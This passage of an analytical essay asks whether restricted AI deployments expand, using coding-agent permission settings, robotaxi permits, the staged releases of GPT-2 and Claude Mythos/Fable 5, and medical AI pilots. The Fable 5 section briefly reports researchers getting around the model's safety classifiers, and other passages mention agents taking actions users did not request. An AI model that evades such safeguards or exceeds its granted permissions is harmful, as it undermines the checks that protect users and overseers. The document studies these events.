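The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, and people probably understate their carelessness. An experiment commissioned by Anthropic measured behaviour directly. In it, 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and one request in each session was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Trust in the agent could hardly have grown that much within one session, so fatigue is the likelier cause, though after 50 harmless requests testers may also have come to expect another. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and programmers on a real project might have been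 more alert.

If fatigue explains much of why users widened permissions, the narrow setting itself created pressure for a wider one, which is the opposite of a thermostatic response. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so a small annoyance has plenty of time to build up.

Fatigue does not determine whether people loosen or tighten permissions, though. They could also end the interruptions by having the software refuse everything that needs approval, and on 6 November Anthropic added an optional setting that does this. People who approved everything evidently wanted the software to finish the work as well as stop interrupting them.

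Salerno and colleagues warn companies against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Anthropic instead took the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users were clicking by reflex, in which case the questions gave them little protection. That is a reason to replace the questions, but it does not show that users wanted an agent that asks less. Even so, users' approvals under the narrow setting became part of the case for abandoning it.

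The new default makes later figures harder to interpret. Until 14 August, most users had to do something to get fewer questions, so the winter and June figures largely reflect choices. Since then, many new sessions have used the automatic mode unless the user or an employer chose otherwise, so a rise in its use would not show that anyone had asked for it. Anthropic acknowledged that defaults affect the February study too. Everyone began with questions, so people who had never wanted them would seem to relax as they learned where the settings were.

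The available choices also matter. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The agents tended towards one of two extremes, either asking questions often or asking few and giving users little control. Users who wanted something in between had few options, like the voters in Volokh's camera example who thought limited cameras were a waste of money. But unlike a town that has bought cameras, a user loses nothing by going back to narrower permissions, and Michael and Roesner note that commercial agents let people revise their permissions later.

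### Where users stop, and what happens after a mistake

Some people were satisfied with narrow permissions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. Almost everyone (98.1%) was fairly comfortable letting an agent read files without changing them, but 56.1% said they would never give it full administrative control of a computer, and 61.7% would never give it sensitive data. Granting the first kind of access did not make these people want to grant the others.

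In the same survey, 58.9% said they would never let an agent see their email or other personal information. Companies now offer similar kinds of access. Since July, Claude has been able to send email through Microsoft 365 if an administrator allows it, and in November Anthropic began letting American subscribers link their bank accounts. The number of people who accept these offers will be better evidence of what users will allow than their survey answers.

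People may also keep a narrow permission and still approve almost everything. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

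About 60% of the unrequested actions in that group still went ahead, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 that did. The settings alone therefore make these users look more cautious than they were. Claude Code's 97% approval rate suggests this may also be true of programmers who never changed the original default.

An agent's mistakes can push people back towards caution. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about 200 Americans to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which of their data it could share. In 5 of the 20 permission questions, the assistant mistakenly requested something that the task did not need. When the assistant made no mistake, 82.8% of people chose "always share" at least once, compared with 74.4% when it did. The share who chose "never share" at least once was 68% without a mistake and 78.8%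 with one.

The result for "never share" is more convincing than the one for "always share". There were 15 questions without a mistake and only 5 with one, so people had fewer chances to choose either option on the questions with a mistake. This may partly explain why fewer people chose "always share" on those questions, but it should also have reduced the number who chose "never share", and that number was higher.

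People reacted much less to a mistake they did not recognize. They shared information about 38% of the time when they saw that the assistant did not need it, and about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it did. A programmer may likewise tighten an agent's permissions after it deletes a folder, but not after it copies a file to the wrong place unnoticed. However, the study used hypothetical choices about personal data and did not track how long participants' caution lasted.

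Other people's mistakes may have a similar effect. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had become more careful after reading "horror stories" about agents.

### Did the automatic mode keep people from switching off all checks?

Anthropic offered the automatic mode partly as a safer choice for people who would otherwise run Claude Code with no checks. If those people switched to it, it was a stabilizing mechanism, closer to satisfied demand than to a pressure valve, because it gave them the uninterrupted runs they wanted. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted the mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. This shows that one customer had the problem, but not how many of its engineers would have switched off the checks.

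Anthropic's published figures don't settle the question either. For the 25% of sessions that began with checks off, there is no comparable figure from before the preview in March or after the new default in August. The February study measured sessions in which users approved nothing by hand, which may not be the same thing. The growth in standing approvals is also inconclusive, because the automatic mode ignores the broadest ones but leaves them in the user's settings. Someone who wrote one in May and moved to the automatic mode in June would still count towards the 49.5%.

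In an invented example, 25% of sessions start with no checks before the automatic mode is introduced, and 25% start in automatic mode afterwards. Those automatic-mode sessions could otherwise have started in either of the other two settings.

| How sessions start | Before | After, if the mode replaces running without checks | After, if it replaces manual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks first | 75% | 70% | 50% |
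| Automatic mode | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| No checks | 25% | 5% | 25% |

The automatic mode is equally popular in both outcomes, so adoption figures would not distinguish them. In the first, four-fifths of the unchecked sessions have disappeared. In the second, all the unchecked sessions remain, and a person no longer approves each action in a third of the sessions where one used to.

Even the second outcome might be an improvement. If unchecked sessions would otherwise have risen to 35%, the automatic mode kept 10% of all sessions from running unchecked.

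Anthropic released the mode to some plans before others, which makes it possible to estimate what would have happened without it. Team customers could use it from 24 March, but Pro subscribers only from the week of 18 May. If the share of unchecked sessions fell on the Team plan over those eight weeks compared with the Pro plan, the automatic mode probably caused the difference. Anthropic would have to follow the same accounts throughout, because both plans were gaining new users, and leave out companies whose administrators had blocked one of the modes. A randomized trial would give clearer evidence. For a few months, Anthropic could make the automatic mode the default for a random half of new accounts and leave the other half with permission questions.

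The same records could show whether people who start in automatic mode later switch off all checks. Employers worried about that can already restrict file edits. Since 30 October, Anthropic has offered an optional setting that stops Claude Code's file-editing tools from changing anything outside the user's working folders, whichever permission mode the user chooses.

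## Restricted releases and pilots: which stayed limited and which grew

Programmers can loosen an agent's permissions by themselves, but a robotaxi company needs a regulator's consent to remove its safety drivers, and customers can use a restricted AI model only if its developer lets them. Some of these limits have lasted longer, as one might expect when another party must agree to lift them. But robotaxi service in California grew from 30 cars working at night to hundreds of thousands of rides a week in about four years.

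### Robotaxis in California

Two state agencies regulate robotaxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may drive themselves on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

| Date | What the state allowed |
|---|---|
| September 2014 | Companies could test cars with a safety driver |
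| October 2018 | Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, could test without one |
| June 2021 | Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, could give free rides with nobody at the wheel |
| June 2022 | Cruise could charge for these rides, with up to 30 cars, at night, in part of San Francisco |
| August 2023 | Cruise and Waymo could charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour |
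| March 2024 | Waymo could expand to Los Angeles and the area south of San Francisco |

The state designed each permit partly as a trial for the next. A company that wanted to remove its safety drivers could cite the miles it had driven with them, so success under one permit became the main argument for granting the next, as in Volokh's school voucher example.

Opposition grew along with the service. Before the August 2023 vote, San Francisco's fire department had already recorded more than 50 cases of robotaxis getting in its way that year. The city asked the commission to wait, but the commission approved the expansion by three votes to one. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet while it investigated.

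On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The agency said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged her, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive resigned in November. In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the business, stopped funding it.

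The accident was a serious setback for Cruise but only a brief one for Waymo. In February 2024 the commission's staff suspended Waymo's expansion request for up to 120 days, but they approved it on 1 March, over objections from local governments. Waymo had reported about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023, and by August 2024 it was giving 100,000 a week.

One reason is that California issues permits to companies, so the DMV could remove Cruise from the roads without deciding anything about driverless cars in general. The complaint about the video also concerned Cruise's honesty, and Waymo could argue that it had a different record. In a 2024 study that Waymo wrote with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims per mile than human drivers. Waymo had an obvious interest in the result, but the study gave regulators a reason to treat the two companies differently. Passengers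 who had liked driverless rides still wanted them and could now get them from Waymo in San Francisco. Alphabet also kept funding Waymo, committing another $5 billion in July 2024.

The accident may still have slowed the industry as a whole. Cruise was carrying passengers in several cities and preparing to enter more, and some of those cities probably got robotaxis later as a result. We can't infer from Waymo's growth how many rides two competing companies would have provided.

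Waymo has since repeated much the same sequence in other cities. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that the company began serving people from an interest list in Dallas in February 2026, carried nearly 150,000 of them, and opened the service to everyone on 4 August. By then it was already running driverless tests at an airport and planning tests on freeways. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before the company began admitting them, and puts the total at 14 cities. On 14 October Waymo dropped the interest lists in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

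Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calls this a record after a sluggish summer and notes that Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. The empty miles are only weak evidence that demand may be nearing its limit in some places, since a robotaxi also drives empty on its way to a passenger or a charger. Reaching that limit would be a kind of satisfied demand.

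New York has kept a much tighter limit. In August 2025 New York City let Waymo test up to eight cars with a trained specialist at the wheel. In early 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis elsewhere in the state, but she withdrew the plan in February because the legislature did not support it. Waymo still wanted to expand, but the limit held because the company needed new legislation and taxi drivers had organized against it. In California, two state agencies made the decisions, and San Francisco could not overrule them.

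### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

A developer that restricts its own model can change the restriction without asking a regulator, but it cannot control what other developers release.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several plausible paragraphs. The company published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Some researchers complained that they couldn't check OpenAI's claims. The company released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent computer science graduates had already published their own version, trained with about $50,000 of computing. The delay gave people nine months to study the risks, but it did not reduce demand for the full model and could not have kept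 such a model out of circulation for much longer.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was more dangerous to release. It could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious ones, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model only to organizations that would use it for defence, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. But it also said it eventually wanted all its users to have models this capable, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses.

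| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 partner organizations and more than 40 others could use Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic began adding about 150 organizations, in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | Everyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards; existing partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer |
| 12 June | Nobody could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
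| 26 June | The US government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organizations |
| 1 July | Everyone could use Fable 5 again |
| 6 October | Security teams could apply for Mythos 5.1 through a programme with three levels of access |
| 30 November | Approved US public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When a Fable 5 user asks for help with something that might be a cyberattack, or with most questions in biology and chemistry, separate AI systems called classifiers detect the request and pass it to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

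Anthropic first limited who could use the model, but since June it has mainly limited what most people can use it for. That change probably satisfied much of the demand, because a programmer who wants help with ordinary software gets nearly everything from Fable 5 that Mythos 5 could offer. If these customers had been shut out entirely, they would have had a reason to press Anthropic for Mythos itself. Fable 5 may therefore have made an unrestricted release less likely, although the 5% figure can't confirm this, because people who needed help with security work may have tried Fable 5 once and given up, or never used it.

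#### Who wanted wider access

Defenders still wanted the full model, and the early results strengthened their case, an example of accelerating feedback. A limited number of partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July (Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams*, 2026). One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight systems in twelve days, which the firm said would otherwise have taken a larger team several months (Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). An organization outside the programme could see that others were finding flaws in their software, and had reason to fear that attackers would soon find flaws in its own.

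In mid-April the US government was seeking wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). But when Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies, the White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). On 2 June, after further talks with the government, the company announced an expansion about twice as large as the one the White House had opposed.

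Ten days later, the government imposed a much stricter limit after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several vulnerabilities. It applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The company tested the method and found that weaker models, including some of its competitors', could identify the same flaws. It also trained a new classifier that blocked the method more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

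In both the Fable 5 and Cruise cases, a regulator shut down a whole service after one alarming report. Fable 5 returned after 19 days, while Cruise never resumed its driverless service. Anthropic could retrain a classifier in two weeks and nobody had been hurt, whereas Cruise had to repair its relationship with regulators as well as its software. As with Microsoft's Recall, the reaction to Fable 5 changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it.

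#### Did rivals force the release?

OpenAI released a competing model, GPT-5.5, to the public about two weeks after the Glasswing announcement, and security tests suggested that it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026)). On 7 May OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with fewer safeguards, to approved defenders of critical infrastructure.

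Anthropic has never said that its competitors changed its decision. It attributed the June release to better safeguards, but those alone don't easily explain the timing. On 2 June, the company wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it described its own as robust enough. The work was clearly well advanced by then, because Anthropic had doubled the staff assigned to it over the month before the launch. Even so, the company said it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, and it accepted broader safeguards than it would have liked to do so.

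Anthropic had several reasons to hurry. Fortune (2026) noted that the release came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to go public. Each week of delay also gave customers time to move to a competitor for ordinary programming, which has little to do with hacking.

Competition is therefore more likely to have affected when Anthropic released the model than which abilities it released. OpenAI was also reserving its least restricted version for approved users, so Anthropic had little to gain by offering hacking abilities to everyone. If a competitor had released such a model without safeguards, Anthropic's restrictions would have protected far fewer people, and it would have had less reason to keep them. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

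The limit on dangerous uses has held so far, but more people are now exempt from it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced a hand-picked list with an application process that has three levels. The lowest covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities can apply. The middle level adds authorized test attacks on an organization's systems, and only organizations can apply. The highest is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids, whose members Anthropic vets with the US government. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also invited biomedical organizations to apply for Mythos 5.2. The price has also fallen, from $125 per million output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) for Mythos Preview to $40.

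A limit on who gets access can weaken without anyone deciding to remove it. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. If it approved that many, an attacker might steal access from any of them, even if Anthropic had checked each one carefully.

### An eye test that stayed narrow

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or advises retesting in a year. In a trial at ten primary care sites, it detected about 87% of the cases it was meant to find and correctly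 cleared about 90% of the other patients.

The FDA's authorization of IDx-DR covered one disease, one model of camera, and adults aged 22 or over who had not been diagnosed with retinopathy. The FDA later cleared two competitors that diagnose the same disease, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. IDx-DR had made this easier, because later companies could avoid the longer route for a new type of device by showing that their product was substantially equivalent to it. But that shortcut didn't help companies that wanted to diagnose a different disease. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, most of which help clinicians but leave the diagnosis to them.

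Few patients received the AI test for diabetic retinopathy at first. Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues (2023) searched a large database of American insurance claims and found only 15,097 claims for it up to June 2023. The database did not cover every patient, but about 38 million Americans have diabetes, and doctors advise most of them to have their eyes checked every year or two.

Patients' reluctance does not explain such low use. In a trial that Risa Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes either had the AI test during a clinic visit or were referred to an eye specialist. Everyone offered the AI test completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of those referred. Most participants were younger than the patients the original authorization covered, but the result suggests that many people will take the test if a clinic offers it.

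Clinics had less reason to offer it. They had no specific code for billing insurers for the test until 2021, and Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, set a national price of about $45 only in 2022. If the camera, software and staff time cost a clinic $12,000 a year, it would need to perform 267 tests at $45 each to break even. A practice with 150 diabetic patients would lose money even if it tested all of them every year. A large clinic might make a profit, but it would also have to fit the test into its appointments and arrange specialist care for patients who needed it.

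Fear of lawsuits was probably less important, because the maker of IDx-DR accepted responsibility for the system's diagnoses and carried malpractice insurance. Regulation limited the system to one disease, because each new use required evidence and authorization. Cost kept many clinics from using it at all. There is little sign that IDx-DR satisfied demand for AI diagnosis or that the public noticed it enough to react against it.

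Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys machine met stronger resistance. The machine automatically sedated patients during colonoscopies and similar procedures, and could have replaced an anaesthetist at a fraction of the cost. Anaesthetists opposed it, and the FDA rejected it in 2010. In 2013 the agency approved it for healthy adults, provided that an anaesthesia professional was immediately available. That condition removed much of the saving. It was still in place in 2016, when the company stopped selling the machine because few hospitals had bought it. A restriction strict enough to satisfy a new technology's opponents can also make the technology not worth buying.

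### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system made by the company Doctronic could renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The state has an office that can temporarily waive rules for companies testing AI. Under its agreement with Doctronic, a patient pays $4, answers questions about their health, and receives a renewal if the system finds no problem. If the system is unsure, it refers the patient to a doctor.

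The pilot covers about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions and excludes painkillers with a risk of addiction, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The system can only renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Doctronic had to get malpractice insurance for the system, and doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could act alone.

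This last condition builds a larger step into the smaller one, because doctors' review ends once they have checked the required number, without a new public decision. But 250 good renewals are not much evidence about rare mistakes. If doctors find no dangerous errors among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 further renewals in that class would include about 120 dangerous errors.

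Doctronic had reported that its system's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This is weak evidence of how safely the system renews prescriptions, because the figure comes from the company, it concerns a different task, and a plan that matches a doctor's can still be wrong.

Utah officials wanted to save patients time and money, and Doctronic hoped to take the service to other states. The American Medical Association warned that using AI this way without a doctor's involvement could endanger patients. In spring 2026, before the first pilot had run for a year, Utah extended the idea to a new group of patients by letting a second company, Legion Health, test a similar service for a short list of psychiatric medicines.

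Utah can add medicines to its pilot more easily than the maker of IDx-DR can add a disease. It treats a renewal as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, so it can add medicines by amending an agreement. But a clinician must still choose the drug before the system can renew the prescription. A larger step (B), in which AI makes the first prescription, would require a diagnosis, and mistakes would be harder to catch. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let AI prescribe medicines if the state permitted it and the FDA had authorized the system. Some legislators therefore wanted B before the Utah pilot began, so the pilot can't have caused their support.

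### Why famous cases are a poor sample

Anyone who judges limited AI deployments by the well-known ones will overestimate how often such deployments grow. Most people have heard of Waymo and Claude Mythos, but few have heard of IDx-DR and fewer still of Sedasys.

Suppose companies start 100 pilots, of which 20 grow and 80 stay small or close. Journalists cover 18 of the 20 that grow, because millions of people end up using them, but only eight of the other 80. A researcher who collects cases from the news will find 26 pilots and calculate that 69% grew, when the true figure is 20%.

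California's permits provide a less selective list. In early 2020, more than 60 companies had permission to test self-driving cars in the state with a safety driver. By the end of 2025, the DMV had allowed only four companies to move beyond testing: Cruise, Mercedes-Benz, Waymo and the delivery company Nuro. The comparison is rough, because some of the others had merged, run out of money or never intended to offer a service. But most companies with permission to test did not move beyond testing.

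Permission is not enough to make a restricted release grow either. In 2023 California approved Mercedes's Drive Pilot system, which let drivers take their eyes off the road on some motorways at up to 40 miles an hour. In January 2026 the company said it would leave the system out of its updated S-Class after high costs and weak demand, because few drivers wanted to pay for something that worked mainly in traffic jams.

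Spectacular failures also get more news coverage, so a sample of famous cases will contain too many accidents like Cruise's as well as too many successes like Waymo's. It will most often leave out programs that quietly stagnated. Differences in age also distort the comparison, because the FDA authorized IDx-DR eight years ago, while the Utah pilot is less than a year old and may still grow, close or stay as it is.

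A better study would start with a complete list, such as every AI device the FDA authorized in a given year or every pilot a state approved, and follow each item for the same length of time. That would give the share of limited deployments that grew. To learn whether the limited step caused the growth, researchers would also have to follow similar products that regulators or developers refused to release at all.
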